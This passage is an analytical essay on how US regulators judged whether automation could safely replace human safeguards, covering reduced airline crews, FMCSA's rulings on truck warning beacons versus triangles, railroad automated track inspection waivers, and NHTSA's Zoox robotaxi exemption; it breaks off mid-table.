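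Pilots' medical standards make the same assumption. Simons, Maher and colleagues (2025), in *Aeromedical Concerns with Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, describe a "1 percent rule", under which a pilot may fly if the chance of incapacitation is no more than about 1% a year, or roughly one in a million per hour. They credit the second pilot with cutting the risk by a factor of 1,000, to one in a billion per hour, the usual target for a catastrophic failure. Some of that protection would remain in cruise while the second pilot sleeps, because the autopilot can hold the airplane steady, but only if something reliably wakes that pilot.

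### Do the manufacturers have an answer?

The manufacturers' best reply is that once someone has named an unlisted function, engineers can design for it. Airbus's stated aims for the solo cruise include managing incapacitation and drowsiness, reducing the risk of error and allowing a safe toilet break. Some small aircraft can already land themselves if the pilot is unable to fly, and others descend automatically when the cabin loses pressure.

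Matching a human colleague is also less demanding than it sounds. European rules already let one pilot nap at the controls for up to 45 minutes while the other flies, then take 20 minutes to recover. A colleague can take four minutes to notice a subtle problem. A monitor that detected a pilot's complete collapse within seconds would do better than a human colleague at that task, though it might still miss confusion.

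This reply shows that the obstacle may be temporary, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence. It is also weaker for airliners with only one pilot on board. Rutten and colleagues reason that such an airplane would have to be able to fly itself, since nobody else could take over during takeoff or landing. The pilot would then be there mainly to make decisions in unforeseen situations, after hours with little to do.

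### Do the unions?

Pilots' unions have jobs at stake, and they used many of the same arguments to defend the flight engineer, whose removal did not bring the loss of safety they feared. A union white paper on reduced crews, published by Cleared to Dream, estimates that 99.9994% of malfunctions in which pilots intervene end without an accident, and attributes this to teams of at least two. The estimate has no comparison group, so it can't show how often one pilot would have done just as well.

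The NLR team had no such stake, although much of its evidence on fatigue and impairment came from pilots, who may dislike the proposal. Simons was a subcontractor on the study, and ALPA reprinted the aeromedical paper. A US accident count in the companion report depends least on pilots' opinions. From 1980 to 1989, investigators recorded 51 cases of pilot incapacitation on scheduled airline flights, and the other pilot landed safely every time. Charter and other on-demand flights had 32 cases and 32 deaths, all on single-pilot flights. Those airplanes were generally smaller and had little of today's automation, and mild illnesses on charter flights may have gone unrecorded. Even so, it is hard to explain the contrast without the second pilot.

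### Forty years of flying Citations alone

Several older Cessna Citation business jets require two pilots, but for about 40 years the US Federal Aviation Administration granted exemptions that let pilots who had completed approved training fly them alone. About 1,250 aircraft were affected, according to *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* (Comoglio, 2026).

The FAA ended the Citation single-pilot authorization in September 2026. Godlewski (2026) reported in *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization* that the agency had found that Citations flown by one pilot had twice the accident rate of those flown by two. It had also found that training providers had trained pilots improperly, kept incomplete records and in some cases falsified records. The FAA denied or rescinded the exemptions of 13 of the 14 providers.

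The doubled accident rate doesn't show how much a second pilot improves safety. Some of the lone pilots had not received the training the exemption required, and people who fly their own jets probably differ from professional two-person crews in experience and in the trips they make. *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions* (Ryan, 2026) reports that business-aviation groups have questioned the decision and asked the FAA to release its data. The exemption had replaced the second pilot with a training requirement, and for years nobody effectively checked that training providers were meeting it.

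## Why was the same evidence for truck warning lights rejected in 2024 and accepted in 2026?

FMCSA, the US trucking regulator, ruled twice on whether flashing cab beacons could replace the warning triangles that drivers put out behind a stopped truck. It considered the same two studies of the beacons both times, but refused an exemption in December 2024 and granted one in October 2026.

Waymo and Aurora applied together, and FMCSA opened their request to public comment in March 2023. By statute, the agency may grant an exemption only if the exemption "would likely achieve" at least the same level of safety as there would be without it. The applicant has to analyze the safety effects and name the specific measures it will take to maintain safety. It must supply evidence that equivalent safety is likely, but it doesn't have to prove it.

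### A test track in Virginia and a highway in Texas

Waymo paid the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, a road-safety research center, to run a closed-track test in 2022. The 48 participants, half driving by day and half by night, each came upon a stopped truck in three places: on the shoulder, in the lane ahead, and on the shoulder after a curve. In each place, 12 daytime drivers saw a truck with beacons and 12 saw one with triangles. The researchers recorded whether the drivers detected the truck and how they responded, and asked which device they preferred.

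For its test, Aurora parked a truck on the right shoulder of Interstate 45 in Texas and used the truck's sensors to track more than 7,000 passing vehicles, whose drivers did not know about the study. It displayed beacons for eight minutes, then triangles for eight minutes, and repeated this on a straight stretch, a left curve, a right curve and beyond the crest of a hill, by day and by night.

According to the companies, participants in the track study preferred beacons, and in the Texas study similar shares of drivers reacted to the two devices, at similar distances. Neither study could count crashes, so both used substitute measures.

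### Why FMCSA refused

FMCSA's simplest objection was that the companies' request didn't specify the lights precisely enough. They wanted at least one rear-facing light on each side of the cab, somewhere between the top of the mirrors and the top of the cab, or "any configuration of similar effectiveness". The Virginia test had used lights 110 inches above the ground, and Aurora's report gave the height of its lights only in relation to the mirrors. Evidence about those lights couldn't support every arrangement the request allowed, and the agency would have struggled to check who was complying.

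The companies also asked for the exemption to cover every "similarly situated" operator of driverless trucks in the country. They didn't name the operators or estimate how many trucks would use it. FMCSA answered that it rarely grants industry-wide exemptions but might still consider better-defined beacons for named companies in particular places.

The most serious gap in the evidence was that neither study included a stopped truck with no warning device. If passing drivers mostly react to the sight of a large truck with its hazard flashers on, they will react about equally often whether it also has beacons, triangles or nothing. A study that compares only beacons with triangles will then find them equivalent. Drug researchers often add a placebo group for the same reason when they compare a new drug with an old one.

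Beacons that add nothing would still pass the legal test if triangles add nothing either. The danger is in places where drivers can't see the truck until late, because a triangle might help there in a way that a beacon can't. A study done where the truck is in plain view would miss this difference.

For this reason, the result after the curve in Virginia matters more than the overall averages. By day, 9 of 12 drivers detected the truck with beacons, and 12 of 12 detected it with triangles. FMCSA called the beacons' performance there "significantly worse", but the difference is not statistically significant. If the devices were equally good, three misses among the 24 drivers would all fall in the same group about 22% of the time.

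The night results don't settle it. Three drivers failed to press the button that signaled detection, two with beacons and one with triangles. Two of the three were after the curve, but FMCSA couldn't tell from the report which two. Across day and night, drivers after the curve missed the truck either five times with beacons and never with triangles, or four times with beacons and once with triangles, out of 24 each. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the first about one time in 20, and a gap as large as the second about one time in three.

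Still, FMCSA didn't have to show that beacons were worse, because the burden of proving equivalence was on the companies. With 3 misses in 12, the true miss rate could be above 50%, so the test gave no assurance about curves.

The positions of the two devices are another reason to worry about curves. A triangle stands behind the truck, while a beacon sits on the cab, about 60 feet ahead of the rear bumper on a truck with a 53-foot trailer. The beacon therefore has to be visible from farther away to warn an approaching driver at the same moment as the triangle. The table shows how much farther, using the longest triangle distance that the rule sets for each kind of place.

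| Where the truck has stopped | Farthest triangle behind it | Extra distance at which the beacon must be visible | Time to cover that distance at 70 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way road | 100 feet | 160 feet | 1.6 seconds |
| Divided highway | 200 feet | 260 feet | 2.5 seconds |
| Near a curve or hilltop | 500 feet | 560 feet | 5.5 seconds |

A bright flashing light high on the cab can easily make up the difference on a straight road, but its brightness doesn't help if a bend or hill hides it. The companies replied that both studies had included curves and that Aurora's had included a hill. But FMCSA found that the posted limit on Aurora's left curve was 75 miles an hour, so the curve can't have been sharp.

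One of the agency's two weaker criticisms of the Texas study was that a smaller share of drivers had reacted to beacons than to triangles in five of the eight scenarios. The overall share was 2.75% higher for beacons, though, and the gaps were small. If the devices were equally effective, beacons would trail in at least five of eight scenarios about 36% of the time by chance.

FMCSA also objected that the beacons had been on for only about 64 minutes in total. But precision depends on the number of drivers, and about 3,500 passed each device. If roughly half of them reacted, the margin of error for the overall difference between devices would be about 2.3 percentage points either way. That is respectable for one stretch of Interstate, although the real uncertainty is larger because drivers in a group often copy the car ahead. For a single scenario, with about 440 drivers per device, the margin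 would be nearly 7 points. A larger sample at the same spots would not have shown what happens in fog or snow, or on a sharp bend.

The remaining objections were about how driverless trucks would use the lights. In both studies, people had apparently switched on the beacons, so neither showed that an automated truck would do so promptly. The companies promised to guard against electrical failure but didn't show how. They also had no evidence about trucks lying on their side, or about trailers taller than the cab, which could hide the lights from drivers behind.

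### Three months at a time

Aurora sued over the refusal in 2025, arguing that it would hold back the industry for "no valid or lawful reason", as Land Line reported. FMCSA gave the company a waiver that October, and the suit ended on October 24.

A waiver must meet the same safety test as an exemption, but it lasts at most three months and FMCSA can grant one without asking for public comment. Under 49 U.S.C. 31315(a), waivers are intended for "unique events". FMCSA wrote into Aurora's waiver that it would reissue it unless a problem arose, and did so three times. The last reissue, *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements* (2026), ran from July 10 to October 9, 2026. Together the waivers gave Aurora the equivalent of a year-long exemption, and FMCSA did not invite comments on the company's new application until six months into that year.

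The terms did specify details that the 2023 application had left vague. FMCSA's *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements* (2025) required each truck to have a rear-facing amber light on each side of the cab and a forward-facing one, all at least 100 inches above the ground and at or above the top of the mirrors. The lights had to meet a named brightness standard, flash at a different rate from the hazard flashers, and have more than one power source. They had to come on as soon as possible, within ten minutes, and keep flashing until the truck moved again or someone recovered it. The minimum height was ten inches lower than that of the lights in the Virginia test.

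FMCSA also limited where and how the trucks could operate. They had to run mainly on Interstates, which have few sharp curves. They couldn't carry passengers or hazardous materials, or pull double trailers or tanks. An operator had to report any crash within five days if the beacons were on or should have been on. At the end of the term, it had to report any malfunctions and how often, how long, where and why the beacons had flashed. FMCSA could end a carrier's waiver if safety fell.

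Any other company with Level 4 trucks could join by certifying, under penalty of perjury, that it had the beacons and could meet the terms. It could start as soon as FMCSA acknowledged the notice, or after one business day if the agency did not respond. Kodiak, another developer of driverless trucks, joined this way.

Aurora used this period as evidence when it applied again. From October 10, 2025 to January 9, 2026, it ran 34 trucks under the waiver for more than 500,000 miles, and their beacons flashed for a total of nearly ten hours. Aurora reported no faults, and no collisions involving a stopped truck using its beacons. FMCSA said in April 2026 that nobody had reported a crash under any of the waivers.

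The mileage has little bearing on the question because a warning device is useful only while the truck is stopped. By the rule of three, ten hours without a crash rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 0.3 an hour, or one crash every three hours and twenty minutes, which is worse than anyone expects of either device.

The clean record proves little. Suppose, for illustration, that passing vehicles hit a stopped truck with triangles once in 10,000 hours. Ten hours would then pass without a crash 99.9% of the time, and if beacons were ten times as dangerous, 99% of the time. Showing that beacons are no worse than triangles would take about 30,000 hours without a crash. If 2,000 trucks used beacons as often as Aurora's did in those three months, that would take nearly 13 years.

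The waiver period is better evidence on two narrower points. It showed that automated trucks could use the lights in service, which the earlier studies had not shown, and that the equipment worked throughout.

The waiver required reports on how the beacons performed, and FMCSA could also have asked for reports on how passing drivers reacted to them. Aurora's trucks have sensors that can track passing traffic, and the Texas study used sensors on a parked truck to measure how early drivers moved over. Over many stops, FMCSA would have built up evidence from different curves, weather and times of day. Regulators gathered the evidence for ETOPS in a similar way, from individual engine shutdowns.

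### What changed by October 2026

In its new application, Aurora asked for a five-year exemption, proposed terms like those of the waivers, and attached the same two studies from 2022. FMCSA granted the exemption from October 7, 2026 to October 7, 2031, in a notice dated October 9, 2026 (Federal Register document 2026-20734). *U.S. Approves Beacons Instead of Triangles for Certain Level 4 Autonomous Trucks* (Cruz, 2026) describes the terms. The beacons must now come on within five minutes, half the time allowed by the waivers and the triangle rule. Operators must file annual reports and report certain crashes within five days. They may use the exemption only in the area and conditions for which they have validated their trucks.

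| FMCSA's objection in 2024 | Position in October 2026 | Resolved? |
|---|---|---|
| Vague description of the beacons | Terms set the mounting, brightness and power supply | Yes |
| People, not the automated system, turned on the lights | Automated trucks used them for nearly ten hours in one three-month period | Largely |
| No plan for electrical failure | Redundant power required | Largely |
| No monitoring | Annual reports and crash reports | Partly, because crashes are too rare to be informative |
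| Industry-wide scope | Any Level 4 operator may still join, but must notify FMCSA and show that it meets the terms | Partly |
| Drivers missed the truck after a curve | Same studies; use limited to each truck's validated area | Partly at best |
| No test without a warning device | Same studies | No |
| Evidence from one track and one stretch of highway | Same studies, plus a short service record | Barely |

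In 2024, FMCSA treated missing details as a reason to refuse the exemption. In 2025, it supplied those details itself as conditions, which solved most of the problems that conditions could solve. The problems that needed another experiment remained when it granted the exemption. Its finding that Aurora's evidence and the new controls together ensure equivalent safety therefore rests largely on the controls, none of which makes a beacon visible around a bend.

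FMCSA also changed how it treated the danger to people who put out triangles. In 2024, it gave no credit for removing that danger. In 2026, as Cruz reported, it emphasized that beacons spare drivers from getting out to place triangles in traffic. The benefit would be more direct in ordinary trucks, where drivers still do this, but FMCSA did not adopt Aurora's suggestion to extend the exemption to them.

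The government had also changed. FMCSA published its refusal less than a month before Joe Biden left office. Under Donald Trump, the transportation department announced in April 2025 that it wanted to remove unnecessary regulatory barriers to automated vehicles, and in August it exempted Zoox's robotaxis from several equipment standards. Politics may not have decided the case, since Aurora also returned with a better-defined device and a service record. But the new evidence is too weak to explain the reversal on its own. More plausibly, officials in 2026 were willing to accept more uncertainty in return for conditions and the benefits they expected from driverless trucks.

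### Objections from truckers and unions

FMCSA received 51 comments on the first application, with 25 in favor, 25 raising concerns and one neutral. The second drew 364, many from truck drivers who opposed it, according to Land Line's *OOIDA pokes holes in driverless truck exemption request* (2026).

The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which represents truckers who own their vehicles, opposed both. It argued that two isolated studies could not cover the curves, hills, weather, trailers and failures that a national rule has to allow for. Its other main concern was breakdowns, since a truck often stops because a system has failed. In 2023, OOIDA said that triangles and flares don't depend on vulnerable technology, Land Line reported. The requirement for redundant power covers the ordinary case of a dead battery, but it helps less in a fire or a rollover, which could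 disable both power sources or hide the lights.

Michael Eaton, who commented on the second application, said that the main purpose of triangles was "advance warning distance" rather than visibility. He described the rule's function more precisely than the companies had. They compared how many drivers reacted to each device, but on his reading the test should be how much time each device gives a driver who can't yet see the truck.

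The unions objected to the procedure too. The Transport Workers Union wanted larger studies that could lead to a new standard, and the Transportation Trades Department thought a request this broad should have been a petition to change the rule. They have a point, since the 2026 exemption is open to a whole class of operators for five years and works much like a new rule. Changing the rule would also have made FMCSA consider ordinary trucks.

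Others commented on how passing drivers would interpret the lights. Aurora's *An Update on Warning Beacons* (2025) compares the beacons to those on emergency and construction vehicles. That familiarity could help drivers notice the flashing amber lights, but it could also lead them to wrongly expect a slow vehicle or a road crew. Some opponents feared that the public would grow used to the lights and ignore them.

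Supporters replied that triangles can blow over and that putting them out is dangerous. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, which represents state licensing officials, called placing them "an antiquated practice" in comments reported by Land Line's *Autonomous vehicles the driving force behind warning device study* (2026). It said walking along the road to place them may create more risk than the stopped truck does, but gave no figures for either risk.

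Both sides had a stake in the decision. OOIDA's members compete with driverless trucks, and Aurora expects to run thousands of trucks under the exemption within five years. OOIDA also asked the government to make developers publish their safety data. That request was reasonable, because under the waivers an operator could mark its reports as confidential business information, and FMCSA promised to withhold them as far as the law allowed.

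### Has anyone measured how much triangles help?

Almost nobody has tested warning triangles, and the results are inconsistent. FMCSA, which requires the triangles, has never run an experiment on them. It acknowledges in *Warning Devices for Stopped CMVs*, a page about its research plans, that it lacks "a baseline level of safety" with which to compare an alternative. It therefore had no figure for the level of safety it asked Waymo and Aurora to match.

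A crash experiment would be unethical, because it would mean leaving some trucks without a warning to see how many got hit. Researchers have studied passing drivers instead, mostly decades ago. FMCSA's *Study of Warning Devices for Stopped Commercial Motor Vehicles* summarizes three of these studies:

- Lyles (1980) found that drivers slowed down by day when there were triangles near a stopped vehicle, but that a stopped vehicle without triangles had a comparable effect.
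- Knoblauch and Tobey (1980) also found that triangles reduced speeds by day, though less than flares and other devices did.
- Allen, Miller and Short (1973) found that in some circumstances drivers were less likely to steer away from a stopped vehicle when it had triangles.

Lyles's finding is what one would expect if drivers react mainly to the vehicle, a possibility the Virginia and Texas studies left open. The 1973 result raises a doubt about using drivers' reactions as a surrogate, because drivers who don't swerve may have missed the warning or may have understood the situation early and seen no need to move. If a good warning can produce fewer visible reactions, counting reactions, as Aurora did, doesn't reliably show which device is better. Many of the older studies also used the wrong number of triangles, put them in the wrong places or combined them with flashing lamps.

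FMCSA announced an experiment in January 2025, less than two weeks after it published the refusal. *Agency Information Collection Activities; Approval of a New Information Collection Request* (2025) describes a closed-course test with 256 drivers, to be run by the same Virginia Tech institute that ran Waymo's test. Each driver will pass four stopped trucks, with and without triangles, on straight and curved road, half of the drivers by day and half by night. Eye-tracking glasses will record when a driver first looks at the truck or a triangle, and sensors in the car will record when the driver steers or brakes. The researchers won't tell drivers the purpose until afterward, and will give them other tasks between trucks so that they don't watch for the next one.

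The design includes the missing condition, a truck with no triangles. FMCSA says that if triangles have little or no effect, it may need to reconsider requiring them. If they help, the size of the effect would give it a baseline for judging alternatives. But the experiment covers only devices that the rules already prescribe, so the drivers will not see a beacon. The study contract runs until September 2027, nearly a year after the exemption took effect.

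## Can a machine inspect railway track in place of a person?

FMCSA had almost no measurements of what warning triangles achieve. Railroads know much more about track inspection, because people and machines have examined the same track for years. Even so, railroads went through seven years of trials, refusals and lawsuits before the regulator let them replace some visits by inspectors with machines across the US.

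The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) issued its first track safety standards in 1971. A qualified inspector must look at the track on foot or from a vehicle moving slowly enough to see it properly. The inspection schedule depends on the track's class, which sets how fast trains may run. According to the FRA's 2023 report to Congress, *Automated Track Inspection Technologies*, main track in the three slowest classes generally needs one inspection a week, and track in classes 4 and 5 needs two. Slower track also needs two if it carries passenger trains or heavy traffic. These rules are a method standard because they set who inspects the track and how often, but not how many defects the inspector must find.

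Railroads also use track geometry measurement systems, lasers and motion sensors mounted on a rail car or locomotive. They measure the distance between the rails (the gage), how straight and level the rails are, and whether one rail is higher than the other. Some ride on ordinary freight trains and need no crew of their own. FRA doesn't require them on most freight track, but every large freight railroad uses them. A railroad that uses them must still make every required visual check unless it has a waiver.

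### What people see and what machines measure

| Condition | Visual inspection | Geometry measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Rails too far apart, uneven or out of line | Finds few | Finds nearly all |
| Poor drainage, washouts, overgrown vegetation | Yes | Not until the track shifts |
| Decayed or broken crossties | Yes | Not until the rails move |
| Cracked or loose joints between rails | Yes | No |
| Damaged parts in switches and crossings | Yes | Mostly no |
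| Cracks inside the rail | No | No; the rules already require a separate automated test |

Machines are far better than people at finding geometry defects. BNSF, one of the largest US freight railroads, told FRA that its inspectors found 4,796 in 39.2 million miles of inspection, while its geometry cars found 64,657 in 97% fewer miles, according to FreightWaves' *FRA slows Class I railroad implementation of improved track and train inspections*. That is about 450 times as many per mile. In 2019, machines found 99.5% of the geometry defects that BNSF identified.

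The Brotherhood of Maintenance of Way Employes Division (BMWED), the union that represents track inspectors, claims that machines can detect only 26% of track defects and that the rest need a human inspector, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026). This figure and BNSF's could both be right, because BNSF counted only geometry defects and the union counted every kind. Neither figure accounts for how likely each defect is to derail a train. The union's claim that the rest need a human inspector is also too strong, since people can't see cracks inside a rail either.

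FRA told Congress in 2023 that no combination of existing technologies could detect every defect its rules cover. Cameras and ground-penetrating radar can examine some of what geometry systems miss, but FRA did not consider them proven to be as accurate or reliable as visual checks.

A railroad could therefore find many more defects in total and still become worse at finding cracked joints. To test for equivalence, a regulator has to compare the two arrangements separately for each class of defect, or at least for each class that can derail a train.

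### What happens to a cracked joint when inspectors come half as often?

The main effect of fewer checks on a defect that only people can see is that it stays in the track longer. If inspectors come every T days, a defect that appears at a random time is there for T/2 days on average before the next check. If each check finds it with probability q, inspectors will miss it (1 − q)/q times on average, and each miss adds T days. The defect therefore stays in the track undetected for T × (1/q − 1/2) days on average.

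| Visual checks | Average wait if each check catches every such defect | If it catches 80% | If it catches half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice a week | 1.8 days | 2.6 days | 5.3 days |
| Once a week | 3.5 days | 5.3 days | 10.5 days |
| Twice a month | 7.5 days | 11.3 days | 22.5 days |

Halving the number of checks doubles the wait if each check catches the same share of defects. The railroads reply that the checks will improve, because inspectors who spend less time riding over sound track can spend more on switches and joints. The table shows how much the checks would have to improve. If inspectors now catch half of these defects at each check, they would have to catch 80% to keep the wait the same. If they already catch more than two-thirds, even catching all of them would not be enough.

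Norfolk Southern reported some evidence for the railroads' argument. When it cut visual checks on about 1,000 miles of track between Virginia and Ohio, its inspectors found defects in switches and similar trackwork at a higher rate than before. The inspectors may have been looking harder, but the trackwork could also have been getting worse.

### BNSF's trials

In 2018 FRA suspended the required schedule of visual inspections on 1,348 miles of BNSF track in Nebraska and Wyoming. BNSF would increase machine testing and cut visual checks in phases, meeting stricter safety benchmarks before each new phase. The union BMWED sued, arguing that only people could spot some defects. FRA replied that most of the defects the union cited also change the track's geometry, so machines could detect them, and that the remaining visual checks would catch the others in time. It added that nobody could test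 a reduced schedule while keeping the full one. The D.C. Circuit accepted these reasons in *Brotherhood of Maintenance of Way Employes Division/IBT v. Department of Transportation* (2019).

Five other railroads ran similar programs. The Federal Railroad Administration (2021) reported that no test territory had had a derailment related to track geometry. That is encouraging, but it covers only the kind of derailment machine inspection is best at preventing. Several railroads also never cut visual checks below the legal minimum, so their results can't show whether going below it is safe.

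In the best-known results, BNSF's rate of geometry defects fell by 63% on its route between Los Angeles and Chicago, and Norfolk Southern's fell nearly fivefold. More frequent testing lowers this rate even if the track deteriorates as fast as before. Suppose 100 miles of track develop 12 geometry defects a year, and the railroad repairs each one it finds. It would find three defects per run if it tested four times a year, but one if it tested every month.

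The lower rate still improves safety, because each defect stays in the track for a third as long. But the improvement comes from the extra machine testing, which needs no waiver. Because the programs increased machine testing and reduced visual checks at the same time, a falling defect rate can't show what the missing visual checks would have found.

### Why did the regulator lose in court?

In January 2021, FRA extended BNSF's relief to the Los Angeles–Chicago route, another 4,635 miles, and set conditions for expanding it further. BNSF then applied to add 4,717 miles, mostly between Chicago and Seattle. FRA refused in March 2022 because an advisory committee of railroads, unions and others was still working on a national approach.

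BNSF sued, and in *BNSF Railway Company v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2023) the Fifth Circuit called the earlier waiver "an unqualified success" and ruled that FRA had barely explained its refusal. The court gave the agency 100 days to decide again. FRA refused again, adding that BNSF had not shown that a wider waiver would improve safety and that its performance so far did not justify one. The advisory committee's working group agreed that automated inspection benefits track safety but could not agree on a recommendation, and its track inspection task ended in March 2024.

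In its second ruling, *BNSF Railway Company v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2024), the Fifth Circuit rejected all of FRA's reasons for refusing to expand the waiver and ordered it to do so. By law, FRA may grant a waiver that is "in the public interest and consistent with railroad safety", so BNSF did not have to show that the waiver would improve safety. FRA had also objected that machines cannot directly detect some problems, including those with drainage, crossties, joints and switches. But it had considered the same problems in 2021 and allowed fewer checks anyway, and it did not explain why its view had changed.

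Judge Graves agreed that the refusal was unjustified but dissented from the order. He read the 2021 conditions as letting BNSF ask for more track, not as promising it, and thought the majority had given too little weight to FRA's expertise. FRA complied with the order in August 2024.

A regulator that wants to keep a method rule should be able to say what the method adds. FRA could describe the benefit of the second weekly check, but it had no estimate of how many dangerous defects the check catches, and it had already stopped requiring it on nearly 6,000 miles of BNSF's track. A regulator can still refuse a waiver without measuring the rule's value, because the applicant normally has the burden of proof. If FMCSA had first needed to know how well warning triangles work, it could never have refused a request to replace them. FRA's main problem was that it contradicted its own earlier decision.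 If it had refused BNSF at the start because nobody had shown that fewer visual checks were safe, it might well have won.

### Two proposals in 2024

In October 2024, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) proposed in *Track Geometry Measurement System (TGMS) Inspections* to require machine tests at least three times a year on busy track and on track that carries passengers or hazardous materials. The tests would be in addition to visual checks, for which FRA said they were "not a substitute". FRA found that the railroads concerned were already testing at least that often.

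Five days later, the Federal Railroad Administration (2024) proposed to define the legal test for waivers. "Consistent with railroad safety" would mean at least as safe as without the waiver, and FRA expected requests to cut visual checks to generally fail unless the new process made up for the loss. To show that a waiver was in the public interest, a railroad could offer evidence that the waiver would not eliminate jobs or required visual inspections. This was one factor among many, not the ban on cutting jobs that some press reports described. The Federal Railroad Administration (2024) withdrew this second proposal on December 31, citing limited resources and its existing guidance.

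### What the railroads asked for and what they got

In April 2025 the Association of American Railroads, the industry's trade group, asked to cut visual track checks from twice a week to twice a month. On December 5 the Federal Railroad Administration (2025) granted part of the request in a five-year waiver open to any railroad, including commuter lines.

| | Railroads' request | Waiver |
|---|---|---|
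| Visual checks, now twice a week | Twice a month | Once a week |
| Inspector travels along each track itself, now every two weeks | Every month | Every two weeks |
| Machine geometry test | Monthly | Monthly |
| Time to act on a geometry defect | 72 hours | 24 hours |
| Time to act on a severe one | 48 hours | At once |
| Return to two visual checks a week if defects exceed a ceiling | After two months | From the next week |

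The ceilings are 2.0 geometry defects per 100 miles tested, and 0.1 for severe ones, which would require trains to slow by two or more track classes. FRA chose weekly checks because they were the most common schedule in the trials, and it plans to consider further cuts after the first year. The Long Island Rail Road has worked under a similar arrangement since the 1970s, with a weekly visual check and a geometry car run every three months. FRA mentioned this arrangement but did not cite a safety record from it.

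In its decision letter, FRA treats the waiver partly as an experiment. It said it needed data to confirm the railroads' claims of earlier repairs, fewer inspector injuries and better efficiency. Railroads can choose whether to collect such data. FRA also pointed out that a railroad that keeps making every visual check can't help show that fewer checks are safe.

The main weakness is that both ceilings count only geometry defects. If inspectors missed more cracked joints under weekly checks, neither number would change. Railroads must report the defects their inspectors find and the causes of track-related derailments, but a fall in reported joint defects could mean better joints or less inspection. Crossovers and diverging routes are also exempt from the monthly machine test.

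FRA can pause a waiver if its own inspectors' findings differ significantly from the railroad's. It could make this comparison a proper test by sending its inspectors over randomly chosen track just after a railroad's check and counting the missed defects. That would give an estimate of q for each class of defect.

### The first year

CSX gave notice that it would start using the waiver on July 1, 2026, according to a BMWED press release quoted in the World Socialist Web Site's *US railroad CSX plans to reduce human track inspections following government waiver* (2026). A CSX inspector told the site that dispatchers send the test trains down the same tracks every time, and that the trains never run on two tracks in the inspector's territory. The waiver should fix that wherever it applies, because it requires monthly tests on all main tracks and sidings.

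By September, union officials were claiming that CSX had cut human inspections by 40% in 90 days and planned to cut its track maintenance workforce by 29%, according to America's Work Force Union Podcast's *BMWED on CSX Cutting Track Workers While Reporting Record Profits*. They also alleged that CSX was pressing workers not to report defects. If that is true, the reports FRA is relying on will understate the track's defects. A large maintenance cut would also make the waiver harder to evaluate, because FRA could not easily tell whether worse track came from less inspection or less repair.

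Norfolk Southern's line through Altoona, Pennsylvania, came under the waiver on August 2. The line had four derailments in 2026, two of them after that date. The railroad told the Altoona Mirror that it had not reduced visual checks in the region. If that is right, the waiver can't have caused the two later derailments. Derailment counts will be misleading unless FRA compares them with the checks that inspectors actually made.

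### Why not keep both?

Unions argue that railroads could have had the benefits of machines without giving up any visual checks. *FRA action opens door for increased automated track inspections* (Lassen, 2025) quotes Jared Cassity of SMART-TD, a union that represents train crews, as saying that "nothing was preventing" railroads from expanding automated inspection. Cassity concluded that the railroads wanted to save on labor. The law supports the first part of this argument. In the 2024 ruling, the Fifth Circuit agreed with FRA that the right comparison was between machines with every visual check and machines with fewer.

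The railroads' supporters answer that companies won't pay for both machine testing and visual inspection indefinitely. Gary Wolf, a derailment investigator, told FreightWaves that it would be like a toll road installing automatic tolling and keeping its toll-takers. Railroads were already doing both, but with only a modest amount of machine testing. Vantuono reports in *FRA Restores ATI Waivers. It's About Time!* that BNSF now plans to test about 5 million miles of track a year, up from 400,000, using sensors mounted under locomotives. If railroads will pay for testing on that scale only when they can save on visual checks, the realistic alternative to the waiver is less machine testing. Counting voluntary testing as part of the baseline also gives a railroad a reason not to volunteer, since anything extra it does raises the standard for its next waiver.

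Brad Kerchof, a former research director at Norfolk Southern, supports fewer routine checks. But he worries that if checks fell to twice a month, a railroad could give one inspector the territory of four and lay off the other three, which he called "just plain unacceptable". Extreme heat, extreme cold or a flood warning can require inspectors to check a lot of track at once. Railroads must still inspect track after floods and storms, but the waiver sets no minimum number of inspectors.

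## What standard applies when no rule ever described the driver?

The rules on stopped trucks, track inspection and airline crews each describe something a person must do, so a regulator can ask whether a machine does it equally well. The US federal vehicle standards, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes, cover equipment such as brakes, mirrors, lamps and glass, and none of them describes driving. The states test and license drivers.

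A driving examiner watches an applicant for perhaps half an hour, and by the rule of three, half an hour without a crash is almost no evidence about a driver's crash rate. The test is still useful because the examiner can assume a lot about any human applicant. A sixteen-year-old already knows what smoke is, what a firefighter's raised hand means, and that a child chasing a ball may not stop at the curb. Software could complete the same half hour perfectly without knowing any of this. A company that removes the driver therefore removes both the skills the license tested and the ordinary knowledge that no examiner had to test.

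Federal law doesn't require anyone to check that the software makes up for this. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and a conventional car can still meet every standard after a company adds sensors and software. Most robotaxis and automated trucks on US roads therefore need no exemption, according to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces a Host of Actions on Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). States can require their own permits.

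### A robotaxi with no steering wheel

Zoox, which Amazon owns, did need an exemption. It designed its robotaxi from scratch, with two rows of seats facing each other and no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Zoox at first certified that the vehicle met the federal standards. NHTSA investigated that claim and closed the case in August 2025, when it granted a limited exemption for demonstration rides. Zoox had to remove or cover every statement that its vehicles complied.

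Later that month, Zoox applied for a commercial exemption. Of the four grounds the law offers, it chose the one for a vehicle whose "overall safety level" at least equals that of a vehicle meeting every standard, according to the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2026). NHTSA asked further questions about the vehicle, the driving system and the company's operations, then invited public comment in March 2026. Zoox had asked to keep parts of its material confidential, so commenters could read only redacted versions.

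NHTSA announced on July 30, 2026 that it had granted the exemption, which runs from July 31, 2026 to July 31, 2028 (NHTSA, 2026). Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year, the most the law allows. It had 105 vehicles at the time. According to Sidley, this was the second such exemption for an automated vehicle and the first for one that carries passengers. In September, Zoox began serving the Las Vegas airport (Fox Business, *Zoox launches robotaxi service at Las Vegas airport*, 2026).

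The exemption covers parts of eight standards. Most of them exist at least partly to help a human driver see, signal or stop.

| Subject of the standard (number) | What it does for a human driver | Related skill that no federal standard covers in an automated driver |
|---|---|---|
| Windshield defrosting and wiping, window glass (103, 104, 205) | Keeps the view clear | Seeing through rain, fog or dirt on a sensor |
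| Rear visibility (111) | Shows what is behind the car | Recognizing a child behind the car |
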